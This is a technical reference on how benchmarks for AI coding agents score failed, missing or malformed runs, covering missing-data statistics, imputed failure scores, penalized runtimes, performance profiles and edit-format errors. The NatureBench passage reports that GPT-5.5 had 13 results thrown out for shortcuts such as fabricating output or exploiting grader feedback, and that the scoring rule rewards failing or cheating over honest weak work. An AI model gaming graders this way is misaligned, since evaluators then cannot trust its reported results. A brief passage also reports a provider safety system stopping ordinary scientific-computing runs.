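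The proof extends this to any number of rounds. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be the results of the two actions in one round, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Now define

$$Y_1' = 1 - Y_2, \qquad Y_2' = 1 - Y_1 .$$

$Y_1'$ equals 1 whenever the second action fails, which has a probability of 0.2. $Y_2'$ equals 1 whenever the first action fails, which has a probability of 0.1. So the new pair has exactly the success probabilities of the weaker actions. Subtracting gives

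$$Y_1' - Y_2' = Y_1 - Y_2 .$$

The first action's lead over the second therefore changes by the same amount in every round, and the same action is ahead at every point. More rounds can't help someone who sees only the winners, but knowing the two actions' average success rate does. That average is 0.85 in one case and 0.15 in the other. The proof covers two actions of equal cost with independent pass-or-fail results.

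Xu and colleagues found this problem on RecoveryBench. They took 12 failed command-line tasks and had three GPT-5.6 models try three actions: retrying, verifying the current result, and replacing the agent. They ran eight attempts for each combination of task, model and action, or 864 in total. For GPT-5.6 Luna, with one attempt per action, two separate rounds gave the same best action or actions 85.4% of the time. In all of those cases, every action had failed in both rounds, so all three tied for first place. The chosen action then succeeded in 1.4% of further attempts. Choosing by agreement between rounds led to success 1.3% of the time, compared with 6.5% when choosing by average result.

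In 487 of the 864 attempts, the model failed to follow the benchmark's protocol, so most attempts were never graded. A ranking of coding agents could likewise look stable because most of the agents deliver nothing. Reporting each agent's delivered score next to its rank would reveal this.

### When missing results can be ignored

Statisticians have studied missing data for decades. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. The field now distinguishes three cases:

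- Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the values. A power cut that stops a random tenth of all runs is an example.
- They are missing at random if the chance depends only on things the analyst has observed, such as the type of task.
- They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing values themselves, even after allowing for everything observed. This happens if an agent tends to crash on the runs where its solution is bad.

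The term "missing at random" is confusing, since the missing data can be concentrated in one type of task. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that researchers have also used it inconsistently.

An average over all finished runs is generally safe only in the first case. In the second, the analyst can correct for the missing runs using the observed data. AI Scientist v2's failures seem to fit the second case partly. It failed in five of its nine runs on the hour-by-hour sepsis tasks, five of 21 on survival tasks and two of 15 on the rest. Averaging within each task first, as Zhou and colleagues did, removes the effect of these differences in failure rates between tasks.

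It doesn't remove any difference between the failed and successful runs on the same task. All 12 invalid files had the wrong columns, rows or identifiers, even though every task came with a format checker. A file with a wrong column can still contain good predictions, so AI Scientist v2's lost work may have been about as good as the rest. That argument would be much weaker for GPT-5.4-mini in FindStatBench, because the model ran out of space on harder problems.

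*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tests a scoring method on simulated data with all three kinds of missing data. It lists slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as causes of results missing completely at random. This may be true of rate limits, but a refusal depends on what the task asks for. For example, a model that refuses security tasks loses results only on those tasks.

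### Worst-case bounds

The observed results alone can't show that data are missing at random, because the values needed to check it are the missing ones. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, therefore starts without any assumption about them and asks what the data still imply. If scores run from 0 to 1, every missing score must lie somewhere in that range. The average $\mu$ that the agent would have had without gaps must then satisfy

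$$\bar c\,S_{\text{finished}} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \bar c\,S_{\text{finished}} + (1-\bar c).$$

The lower limit is the delivered score, and the upper limit is higher by the share of runs that failed. For AI Scientist v2, the range is 0.355 to 0.622. The other three agents scored between 0.474 and 0.518, inside that range, so we can't tell from the data alone where AI Scientist v2 would have ranked if all its files had been valid. Running more tasks wouldn't narrow the range unless the agent also failed less often.

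The same reasoning applies to ranks. In the example with A, B and C, A's mean rank would be 1.0 if it had won all seven tasks it didn't finish, and 2.4 if it had come last on all of them. B's could range from 1.3 to 2.0 and C's from 2.3 to 3.0. A's own-task rank of 1.0 is therefore the most favorable value the results allow.

An analyst can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but the conclusion is then only as believable as those assumptions. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Most researchers who rank models still prefer a single number. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which ranks models by which answers people prefer, assumes that its labels are missing at random and suggests bounds of this kind for future work.

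### Outcomes that exist only for survivors

Worst-case bounds assume that each failed run has a true score that nobody saw. This makes sense when an agent produces a good table but saves it in the wrong folder, but less so when its program never worked. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) warns that standard methods for filling in missing values aren't appropriate if no true value exists.

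Medical researchers face this problem when patients die before the end of a trial. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, argues that the quality of life of a dead patient isn't missing but undefined. He sorts patients into four groups, or principal strata, by whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it. His invented example has these averages for quality of life:

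| Group | Share of patients | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Survive only with treatment | 40% | 600 | dead |
| Survive only without treatment | 20% | dead | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | dead | dead |

The treatment raises survival from 40% to 60%. It also improves quality of life by 200 points among patients who would survive with or without it, the only group where both values exist. But it looks harmful when all survivors are compared, because treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors average 750. One third of the treated survivors come from the group averaging 900 and two thirds from the group averaging 600. The treated average is lower because the treatment keeps very sick patients alive, just as a reliable coding agent can lower its conditional score by finishing hard tasks.

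Rubin's solution is to compare quality of life only among patients who would survive under either treatment. For coding agents, this means comparing two agents on tasks that both finish, as in the matched comparison of Fusion and UCB in *MLE-World*. *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes* notes that nobody can know which patients would survive under either treatment, because each patient gets only one. Without further assumptions, the data in Rubin's example are consistent with a treatment effect anywhere from −200 to +200 in this group. The comparison is easier with agents because both can attempt the same task, but chance can affect which of them finishes on a given run, so several runs per task are better than one.

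A failed agent can also be run again, so it often makes sense to ask how it would have done without the failure, as in the retry of GPT-5.4-mini's failed tasks with a larger limit. *The estimands framework*, a primer on guidance for clinical trials, explains that it usually makes no sense to ask this about a patient who died, since nobody can specify how the death would have been prevented.

Statisticians have objected to principal strata because the group being compared may be small or even empty, which makes the result of little use for decisions. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* makes this point about patients, and it applies to agents too. In Rubin's example, the comparison would ignore the 40% of patients whom the treatment saves.

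Rubin also objects to scoring death as zero, which he says mixes facts with value judgments. If the four groups were equally large, that score would make the treatment's average effect on quality of life $(200 + 600 - 800 + 0)/4 = 0$. A zero is easier to defend for a coding agent that delivers nothing, since its user has nothing to work with. It is still a judgment, and it might be wrong if a bad result is worse for the user than no result.

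### Common support and its cost

When a comparison keeps only the tasks that every agent finished, the task set shrinks quickly as more agents are added. If ten agents each finish 90% of tasks and their failures are independent, all ten finish only about 35% of them ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). The agent that fails most often most affects which tasks remain. If agents fail on the same hard tasks, the remaining tasks will also tend to be easier.

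Public leaderboards often have larger gaps in their data because some agents never ran on some tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) defines the common support as the set of task categories in which every agent has at least one run. A ranking that covers any category outside this set has to rely on assumptions about runs that never took place.

One of Huang's cases is AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 recorded runs by four agents that mostly carry out tasks on websites. The agent based on Llama 3.3 has no runs in VisualWebArena, one of the four groups of tasks. Huang drops that group and weights the other three equally. All four scores fall, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet going from 33.9% to 30.0% and GPT-4o from 32.8% to 27.6%, but the order stays the same. However, the new ranking doesn't cover visual tasks, where GPT-4o had the highest success rate.

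Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyze a leaderboard of 54 models and nine benchmarks, on which only nine models appear in every benchmark. To keep the other models in the analysis, they fit a statistical model that also uses indirect comparisons. In the earlier example, E and F never finished the same task, but they can be compared through G. If two groups of agents have no such link, the statistical model can still produce an estimate, but Hardy and colleagues caution that the estimate then rests on the model's assumptions rather than on data.

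Even with complete results, many leaderboard entries are too close to rank reliably. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified. To see whether the order depends on the mix of tasks, he gave each of the benchmark's 12 software projects equal weight. He counted a lead as real if it was at least two percentage points and its 95% interval excluded zero. Only five pairs had a stable winner. In one more, the conclusion depended on how much weight each project got, and the other 39 leads were too small or too uncertain. When Huang widened the intervals to account for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

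Hardy and colleagues measure the reliability of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences in score entirely reflect lasting differences between the competitors. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with a particular harness, have a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. For rankings of the models themselves, whatever harness they use, reliability falls to between 0.148 and 0.841. The high reliability for complete systems seems to contradict Huang's result, but the two are compatible because Hardy and colleagues look at the whole field, from the weakest system to the strongest, while Huang looks only at the leaders.

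When the leading scores are this close, leaving out a few failures can change the order. Two submissions in Huang's data share first place with 79.2%, or 396 of 500 tasks, and another has 78.8%, or 394 tasks. If three of the trailing submission's failures were unfinished runs and its developer left them out, its score would be 394 of 497, or 79.3%, and it would take first place.

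## What score a failed run should receive

A benchmark that counts every run needs a number for the runs that delivered nothing. This number is called the imputed score. Zero is the usual choice, but whether zero is harsh or lenient depends on the scale. If a run without a valid output scores $f$, the average over all runs is

$$S(f) = \bar c\,S_{\text{finished}} + (1-\bar c)\,f .$$

As before, $\bar c$ is the completion rate and $S_{\text{finished}}$ is the conditional score. Failures lower an agent's average only if $f$, the score given to a failed run, is below the agent's $S_{\text{finished}}$, and they raise it if $f$ is higher.

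Two agents A and B tie when

$$f^{*} = \frac{\bar c_A S_A - \bar c_B S_B}{\bar c_A - \bar c_B},$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are their conditional scores. The first example in this reference had one agent that finished 60% of its runs and got half of those right, and another that finished everything and got 40% right. They tie at $f^{*} = (0.3 - 0.4)/(0.6 - 1) = 0.25$. The first agent is therefore better if delivering nothing is worth more than a quarter of a correct result. That sounds odd, since a wrong answer scores zero in the example. But a user who has to find and undo wrong answers may well prefer a crash. The imputed score is a judgment about how bad a failure is, and the data can't settle it.

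### When failing raises the average

*NatureBench* (2026) has 90 tasks taken from papers in Nature-family journals. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the published method, and has four hours to match the published result. Twelve agents attempted every task once. The score is the relative gap to the published result,

$$g = \pm\,\frac{m - m_{\text{pub}}}{|m_{\text{pub}}|},$$

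where $m$ is the agent's result, $m_{\text{pub}}$ is the published one, and the sign makes higher values better. A gap of 0 matches the paper. A task without a valid score gets −1.0.

For a measure like accuracy, a submission with zero accuracy would score −1.0. For an error measure, a submission with only twice the published error would score −1.0, and one with ten times the published error would score −9. A few such results pull every agent's mean far below its median.

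| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a valid score, of 90 | 90 | 76 | 86 |
| Median gap, valid tasks | −0.007 | +0.001 | −0.105 |
| Median gap, all tasks | −0.007 | −0.055 | −0.121 |
| Mean gap, valid tasks | −4.54 | −3.14 | −3.03 |
| Mean gap, all tasks | −4.54 | −2.81 | −2.94 |

GPT-5.5 leads the twelve agents by median over valid tasks, but Claude Opus 4.7 leads when all tasks are included. One would expect this kind of reversal when failures count.

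The mean instead improves when failures score −1.0. GPT-5.5 completed 76 of 90 tasks (84.4%), so 14 tasks score −1.0. Its mean over all tasks is $(76 \times (-3.14) + 14 \times (-1.0))/90 \approx -2.81$, better than its mean of −3.14 on valid tasks. The mean improves for all ten agents that had failures, because −1.0 is higher than each agent's average valid score. GPT-5.5 even overtakes Qwen 3.7 Max, despite having 14 failures to Qwen's four. By the formula above, it would fall behind again if a failure scored less than about −2.19.

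GPT-5.5 never got a score on one of its 14 missing tasks. It got scores on the other 13, but a language-model judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) threw them out because the agent had taken a shortcut, such as making up its output or exploiting the grader's feedback. These 13 aren't format errors, so the 84.4% doesn't show that GPT-5.5 has trouble producing readable files. The rule also gives agents a bad incentive, because an agent whose honest solution has five times the published error scores −4 and would do better by submitting nothing or getting caught cheating.

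NatureBench avoids most of this by ranking agents on the share of tasks where they match the published result or clearly beat it, so a failed run counts as a miss. GPT-5.5 matched the paper on 44.4% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 47.8%. The median, a secondary measure, is nearly as robust to the choice of failure score, since any score below −0.055 would give GPT-5.5 the same median over all tasks.

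The median can also mislead, because an agent can fail on almost half of its tasks and still have a respectable median. *ParamILS* (2014), which presents a method for tuning a program's settings automatically, reports that settings chosen for the lowest median running time made the program run out of time on a large share of problems, though always less than half.

### When ten tasks decide the score

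The penalty for a failure can also be far too large. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which agents have to make slow code in real Python projects run faster without breaking the projects' tests. The score on each of the 498 tasks is the speedup ratio (SR), which is the agent's speedup divided by a human expert's. If the expert made the code 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, SR is 0.24. If the agent's patch is empty or fails the tests, the benchmark scores it as if the code were unchanged, so a failure scores 0.5 when the expert doubled the speed and 0.01 when the expert made the code 100 times faster.

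This seems fair, as the user is left with the original slow code. The trouble comes from how the benchmark combines the tasks. It uses a harmonic mean, with no task counting as less than 0.001:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(\text{SR}_i,\,0.001)} .$$

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds one unit to the denominator, while a task at the floor adds $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$ units, about twice as much as 498 matched tasks together. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and hit the floor on one would score $498/(497 + 1{,}000) \approx 0.33$. If its one failure were instead on a task where the expert only doubled the speed, it would score 0.998.

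Ma and colleagues added the floor to keep near-zero ratios from dominating the average, but Chen, Sun and colleagues found that these ratios still dominate it (*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, July 2026). In the eight public submissions they examined, the ten worst tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator. One task, with a ratio of 0.00134, accounts for a third of Claude Opus 4.5's denominator. If the agent had matched the expert on that task alone, its score would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.225.

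Chen and colleagues then raised the floor to 0.5. With this floor, a failure can add at most one unit, which is also the most that beating the expert can save, however fast the code. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and eight of the 28 pairs changed order. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which had each beaten the expert on more than 250 tasks, compared with 212 for Claude Opus 4.5. Chen and colleagues argue only that the ranking depends on the floor, not that 0.5 is the right one.

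The harmonic mean would suit a user who ran all 498 workloads equally often, if each took one second with the expert's code. Each would then take $1/\text{SR}$ seconds with the agent's code, so the denominator is the total running time. The user would spend most of that time waiting for the ten slowest workloads, and the score should reflect this. But few users run such a mix, and most people who look at a leaderboard want to know how the agent does on a typical task.

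GSO, a similar benchmark with 102 tasks, scores each patch as pass or fail. A patch passes if it is correct and at least as fast as the reference patch. No single task can move the score by more than about one percentage point, but a crash scores the same as a correct patch that is slightly slower than the reference. The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings order nine of the 28 pairs of models differently, with GPT-5 seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues applied a GSO-style rule to the SWE-fficiency results, that number fell to six. The scoring rule therefore explains part of the difference, and the choice of tasks presumably explains much of the rest.

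### Zero, a baseline or a guess

A score of zero is easiest to defend when a failed run leaves the user where they started. In *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents try to speed up scientific programs, and each task's score is the share of running time saved, so a program that runs twice as fast scores 0.5. A broken program and a correct one that is no faster both score zero, because in either case the user can keep using the original. This assumes that somebody notices the program is broken before relying on it. A hidden checker does this in the benchmark, but users outside it may not have one.

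Auto-MD-bench's zero has a similar meaning, because uninformative predictions score zero there too. On other scales a trivial answer scores more than zero, so a benchmark has to choose between treating a failure as equal to that answer and treating it as worse. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DataSense-Bench*, mostly treat it as worse. Their agents pick five sets of training data for a small language model and predict which set will help it most. An agent without a valid submission gets three different failure scores:

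| Measure | Score for a failure | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use accuracy after training on the top set | 31.67% (the untrained model) | 34.75% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual order | −1 | about 0 |
| Whether the top set was the best of the five | 0 | about 1 in 5 |

On each measure, an agent that submitted random sets without analyzing the data would do better on average than one that failed. That may be reasonable, since random sets take seconds to produce and the failed agent didn't manage even that. But the correlation of −1 assigned to a failed run is also the score for getting the order exactly backwards. An average correlation that includes failures therefore mixes bad predictions with missing ones, and a reader can't separate them without knowing the number of failures.

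Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HEP-Ex-Bench*, derive the penalty from what someone would answer without looking at the data. Their agents write programs for particle physics, for instance to measure the mass of the Higgs boson. The benchmark runs each program on many simulated datasets with different hidden true values. For each dataset, the program reports a value $x$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. With $t$ for the true value and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ for the uncertainty of an expert's analysis, the penalty is

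$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{2}\left(z^2 - 1\right), \qquad z = \frac{x-t}{\sigma}.$$

The first term penalizes vague answers, and the second penalizes answers that are further off than their stated uncertainty suggests. If the program crashes, the benchmark fills in the nominal value from the task description, with an uncertainty as wide as the range of values the task allows. For the Higgs mass, the resulting penalty is about 4.5.

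The penalty for a wrong answer has no upper limit. A program that reports the same precision as the expert but misses by three times its stated uncertainty gets a penalty of 4, slightly less than the penalty for a crash. If it misses by five times, the penalty is 12. A confident error can therefore get a much larger penalty than no answer, which isn't possible on a scale where the lowest score is zero.

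Crashes still lower the score sharply, because the final score is $e^{-2\Delta}$ with $\Delta$ averaged over the datasets. A program that otherwise equals the expert loses about a fifth of its score on the Higgs mass if it crashes on one dataset in 40, and keeps only about 1% if it crashes on half the datasets. Novák and colleagues tested this with deliberately flawed programs, and one that crashed on more than half of the datasets scored 1% of the expert's result. Another that tripled its uncertainties got 88%, and one that understated them got 34%.

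This method needs a range of plausible answers, which most coding tasks don't have. For a bug fix, someone who knows nothing would leave the code unchanged, which fails the tests and scores zero anyway.

### Penalized running times

Researchers who compare solvers have dealt with failed runs for much longer. A solver is a program for a class of mathematical problems. A SAT solver, for example, decides whether a logical formula can be made true. Some problems would take a solver impractically long, so researchers stop any run that reaches a time limit $T$. They then know the solver needs more than $T$, but not how much more.

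The standard remedy is the penalized average runtime, or PAR-$k$, which counts an unsolved problem as $k$ times the limit:

$$\text{PAR-}k = \frac{\sum_{\text{solved}} t_i + k\,T \times (\text{number unsolved})}{N}.$$

*AutoSAT* (2024) gives an example with a limit of 100 seconds and $k = 2$. A solver solves one problem in 80 seconds, runs past the limit on another, and returns nothing on a third. The timeout and the missing result each count as 200 seconds, so the solver's PAR-2 is $(80 + 200 + 200)/3 = 160$ seconds.

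The factor $k$ determines how much time a failure adds to the score, and it can decide the ranking. Suppose solver X solves 95 of 100 problems in 60 seconds each, while solver Y solves 90 of them in 10 seconds each, again with a limit of 100 seconds. X has a PAR-2 of 67 seconds and Y has 29, so Y is ahead. X moves ahead when $k$ exceeds 9.6, and with PAR-10 it has 107 seconds to Y's 109.

The literature has no agreed score for a failed run. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) lists PAR-10 among the most common measures in research on choosing the right algorithm for each problem. *Run2Survive* (2020) considers PAR-10 rather extreme because it depends so heavily on what happens near the time limit, but also points out that a plain average underestimates the risk of a timeout. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) calls the penalty factor arbitrary and notes that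 a solver's penalized time can fall when the limit rises. Under PAR-10, a run that needs 120 seconds counts as 1,000 seconds if the limit is 100 seconds, but as 120 if the limit is 150.

A simple precaution is to report results for several values of $k$. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) does this for three methods that solved 89, 175 and 213 of 240 problems. Their PAR-1 scores are 196, 96 and 54 seconds, and their PAR-10 scores are 1,895, 828 and 358 seconds. Both scores rank the methods in the same order, so readers can rank them without choosing a $k$. Benchmarks for coding agents could easily do the same by reporting results with two or three different scores imputed to failed runs.

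### Performance profiles

Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, wanted to avoid the choice altogether. They objected to leaving out problems that some solver had failed, because this puts the most robust solvers at a disadvantage, and they objected to penalties because the value is subjective. Instead, they divide each solver's time on a problem by the best time any solver achieved on it. The performance profile of a solver is then the share of problems on which this ratio is at most $\tau$:

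$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of problems with ratio} \le \tau}{N}.$$

A failed problem gets a ratio larger than all the others. The exact value doesn't matter, because the profile counts only problems with ratios of at most $\tau$, and a failure is never among them. At $\tau = 1$, the profile shows how often the solver was the fastest. As $\tau$ grows, the curve levels off at the share of problems the solver can solve.

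In the example of X and Y, suppose X solves every problem that Y solves, plus five more. Y's profile stays at 90%, while X's starts at 5% and jumps to 95% at $\tau = 6$, because X takes six times as long as Y on the problems both solve. X is the better choice only for a user who can wait six times as long.

Dolan and Moré found the same pattern among real solvers for control and estimation problems. LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of the problems, but SNOPT solved the most, over 90%, if the user could accept more than 40 times the fastest solver's time on each problem. According to *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017), the main advantage of performance profiles is that they include both speed and success rate.

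Like mean ranks, a profile still depends on which other competitors are included, because every ratio is relative to the best one. As a remedy, *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2018) describes Gould and Scott's suggestion to remove the best solver, redraw the profiles, and repeat until only two solvers are left.

Comparing agents with a fixed reference avoids that dependence. Liu and colleagues report the share of tasks on which an agent's program is correct and faster than the original by at least a given factor. Here are the two best agents on Accelerate Bench's 32 tasks:

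| Correct and at least | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 100.0% | 84.4% |
| 2 times as fast | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| 5 times as fast | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| 10 times as fast | 12.5% | 15.6% |

Sonnet 5.5 delivers a useful speedup on every task, while Opus 5.5 has slightly more very large speedups, though only by one task in the last row. The table uses no imputed scores for failed runs. When Liu and colleagues combine the tasks into one number, the leader depends on the method. Sonnet 5.5 leads on average time saved (67.4% to 59.4%), and Opus 5.5 leads on the geometric mean of the speedups (3.94 to 3.83), which counts a failure as no speedup.

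### Failures of the agent and of the infrastructure

Opus 5.5 missed the lowest threshold on five tasks, and in three of those cases its provider's safety system had stopped the run. Benchmark designers have to decide whether to attribute a failure to the agent before they score the run.

Liu and colleagues draw the line by cause. If the agent's program is wrong, runs out of memory or exceeds the time limit, the run counts. If a cloud machine disappears or the connection to the model fails even after repeated attempts, they don't score the run and fill its place with a new run or a continuation of the old one. For the eight agents that attempted each task three times on the first version of the benchmark, they account for the runs as follows:

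| What happened | Runs | Scored |
|---|---|---|
| Run used for the results | 768 | yes |
| Connection to the model failed after all retries | 215 | no, place refilled |
| Infrastructure canceled the run | 108 | no, place refilled |
| Infrastructure caused a runtime error | 18 | no, place refilled |

A few dozen more runs dropped out for other reasons, mostly because newer runs of the same agent and task were available. The 341 runs lost to infrastructure are 31% of the total in the table. If they had counted as zero, the average score over these runs would have been 31% lower.

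The argument for excluding runs lost to outages is that outages have little to do with the agent's ability. A different week or provider would have produced different losses, so counting them would add noise to a comparison of which model writes better code, and might favor whichever agent ran on a day with fewer outages.

The argument against replacing runs lost to outages is that users suffer outages too. If a service loses three runs in ten, users wait longer and may pay twice, and an average taken after the lost runs are replaced doesn't show this. The risk of losing a run also depends partly on how long the agent takes. If a run has a 5% chance of being cut off in each hour, a one-hour run is lost 5% of the time and an eight-hour run 34% of the time. Slow agents therefore lose more runs, and any one agent loses more of its long attempts. Replacing each lost run with another attempt at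 the same task keeps the mix of tasks intact, but the runs that survive will tend to be the shorter ones.

Both sides have a point, but counting an outage as zero overstates the harm, because most users would just start again and lose some time. One possible compromise is DataSense-Bench's rule for failed submissions, which allows one retry but makes both attempts share the same four hours. Accelerate Bench instead gives a continued run a fresh eight hours. In an earlier snapshot, this took 10 of 91 continued runs past eight hours in total. The most useful report would give the score after replacing runs lost to outages, along with the number of runs each agent lost. Liu and colleagues publish only the combined losses for the eight agents, so users can't tell which service to avoid.

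The three stopped runs of Opus 5.5 are harder to classify. The provider's safety system flagged them as involving cybersecurity or biology, although the tasks were ordinary scientific computing. Claude Code would normally have passed such requests to another Claude model, but the benchmark's setup sent everything to the model under test, so the runs ended. Liu and colleagues count them as zero, which gives Opus 5.5 a score of 59.4%. On the other 29 tasks it scores 65.6%. If Sonnet 5.5's results on the three stopped tasks are used in place of the missing fallback, the score is 65.2%. That is probably closest to what a customer would get, since customers normally have the fallback. Evaluators disagree on how to score such runs. According to Liu and colleagues, the testing company Vals AI publishes results both with the fallback and with refused tasks counted as failures, while Artificial Analysis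 scores an attempt finished by a fallback model like any other.

Sometimes the records don't show what kind of failure occurred. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models on twelve research problems, three times each. Of the 288 runs, 88 scored exactly zero. Of those 88, 15 passed a separate check for a working entry point, instructions and all the required files, 17 failed it, and the check gave no result for the other 56. At least 15 runs therefore delivered a complete submission and still scored zero, which can easily happen because several of the scales put a trivial answer, such as the same prediction for every input, at or near zero. The completion rate would be too low if all 88 zeros were treated as missing outputs and too high if they were all treated as poor science.

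Avanesyan and colleagues exclude runs interrupted by infrastructure problems, but their one-hour limit counts all elapsed time, so a slow connection to the model leaves less time for work. DeepSeek V4 Pro hit the limit in 15 of 36 runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2 of 36. Some of that difference may come from the providers' servers rather than the models, and excluding interrupted runs cannot remove it.

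Even a careful grader causes some failures itself. Liu and colleagues regraded 173 finished programs from two agents twice, without changing them, and ten passed once and failed once. Seven of the ten had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and the other three failed to run once.

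## How output-format failures arise and what they cost

An agent can work out the right answer and still fail because the next program can't read its output. This can happen wherever the model's text passes to other software: when it calls a tool, edits a file, fills in structured data or hands in the final result. The table shows a small error at each of these points. The JSON example comes from a real test described below, and the others are invented. (JSON is a text format for data with named fields.)

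| Where | Malformed output | What the receiving program does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | `{"command": "pytest", "timeout": 60` with no closing brace | Returns an error and asks for a new reply |
| Edit, whole file | `# rest of the file unchanged` in place of 300 lines | Saves the text as it is, which deletes the 300 lines |
| Edit, search and replace | Search for `total/count` when the file has `total / count` | Finds no match and changes nothing |
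| Edit, diff | A header that announces seven lines, followed by six | Rejects the patch |
| JSON data | `888_7th_avenue` as an identifier that must begin with a letter | Rejects the object and names the broken rule |
| Submission file | Columns `index,id,label` instead of `id,label` | Rejects the file, so the run has no valid output |

Most of these errors produce a message, and the agent can correct them if it has time left. The placeholder comment produces no message because comments are valid code. A badly formatted submission file also goes unnoticed until the run is over, unless the agent checks the format first. AI Scientist v2 lost 12 runs on Auto-MD-bench this way.

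*SWE-agent* (2024), which presents an early harness for fixing real bugs, describes a typical way to handle an unreadable reply. The harness sends the model an error message and prompts it again until it returns a readable command. The harness then removes all but the first error message so that old mistakes don't fill up the model's input.

A reply may also contain no command. SWE-rebench, a bug-fixing benchmark, notes that agents sometimes ask a clarifying question or wait for confirmation. A user at the keyboard would answer, but nobody does in an automated run, so the run can end without a patch.

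Sometimes the format makes the right change awkward to express. *PatchWrite* (2026) tested qwen3.7-plus on repairing scientific manuscripts, where each edit names a range of lines and gives the replacement text. The model wrote a legal edit in 144 of 192 cases, and all 144 of those manuscripts compiled. The 48 failures covered every case of two of the eight kinds of fault. In those cases, the model tried to delete the faulty line by sending `EDIT 10 10` with nothing after it, which the format doesn't allow.

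Even the final submit command can fail. In the SWE-agent harness, it worked only 26.5% of the time for Qwen3-235B, according to *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of why coding agents fail.

### Early measurements

In the first experiments on SWE-bench, the model received the bug report and some of the project's files and wrote a patch in a single reply, without an agent. *SWE-bench* (2023) reports how many of these patches could be applied to the code. The last column below divides the number of solved tasks by the number of patches that applied.

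| Model | Patches that applied | Tasks solved | Solved, of patches that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.6% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Claude 2 | 43.1% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26.9% | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 53.6% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

More than half of the patches from Claude 3 Opus, the best model, couldn't be applied. SWE-Llama 13b, which the researchers had trained to write such patches, produced the most patches that could be applied but solved the fewest tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer tasks than Claude 2 overall, but when its patches could be applied, they were slightly more likely to solve the task.

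Writing out whole files instead of patches lowered the share of tasks solved. When Claude 2 was given exactly the files that needed changing, it solved 4.8% of tasks with patches and 2.2% with whole files.

The SWE-agent harness has an edit tool that replaces a range of lines and then runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors without executing it. If the linter finds a serious error, the tool discards the edit and shows the model what went wrong so it can try again. On 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with the linter, 15.0% with the edit tool but no linter, and 10.3% without any edit tool.

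GPT-4 Turbo still made at least one failed edit in 1,185 of 2,294 runs (51.7%). An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance after one failure. This drop doesn't prove that one failure causes the next, since difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place. An AI classifier attributed 23.4% of the unsolved tasks to repeated failed edits and 52.0% to solutions that were wrong or too narrow.

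### Changing only the edit format

Experiments that change only the edit format show how much the format matters. An early example is *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy*, from Aider, an open-source coding agent that supports several formats. On a benchmark designed to catch placeholder comments like the one in the table above, GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with search-and-replace edits and 61% with unified diffs. The number of tasks with such comments fell from 12 to 4.

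Diffs did badly in a larger test two years later. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) tested three edit tools on 16 models in the same harness. Bölük planted small bugs, such as a flipped condition, in files from the web library React, and ran each model on 180 tasks three times. One tool expected diffs in the style of OpenAI's Codex, and another used search and replace. With Bölük's own tool, the model sees a short tag next to each line, such as `2:f1`, and names the tags of the lines to change instead of copying their text. The tag is computed from the line's content, so the tool can reject an edit if the line has changed since the model read it.

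Diffs were the worst format for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 improved from 6.7% to 68.3% when it no longer had to write diffs. These tasks probably exaggerate the effect, because the bug description can name the function and the missing code, leaving the model little to do except edit. Bölük also designed the tool that did best.

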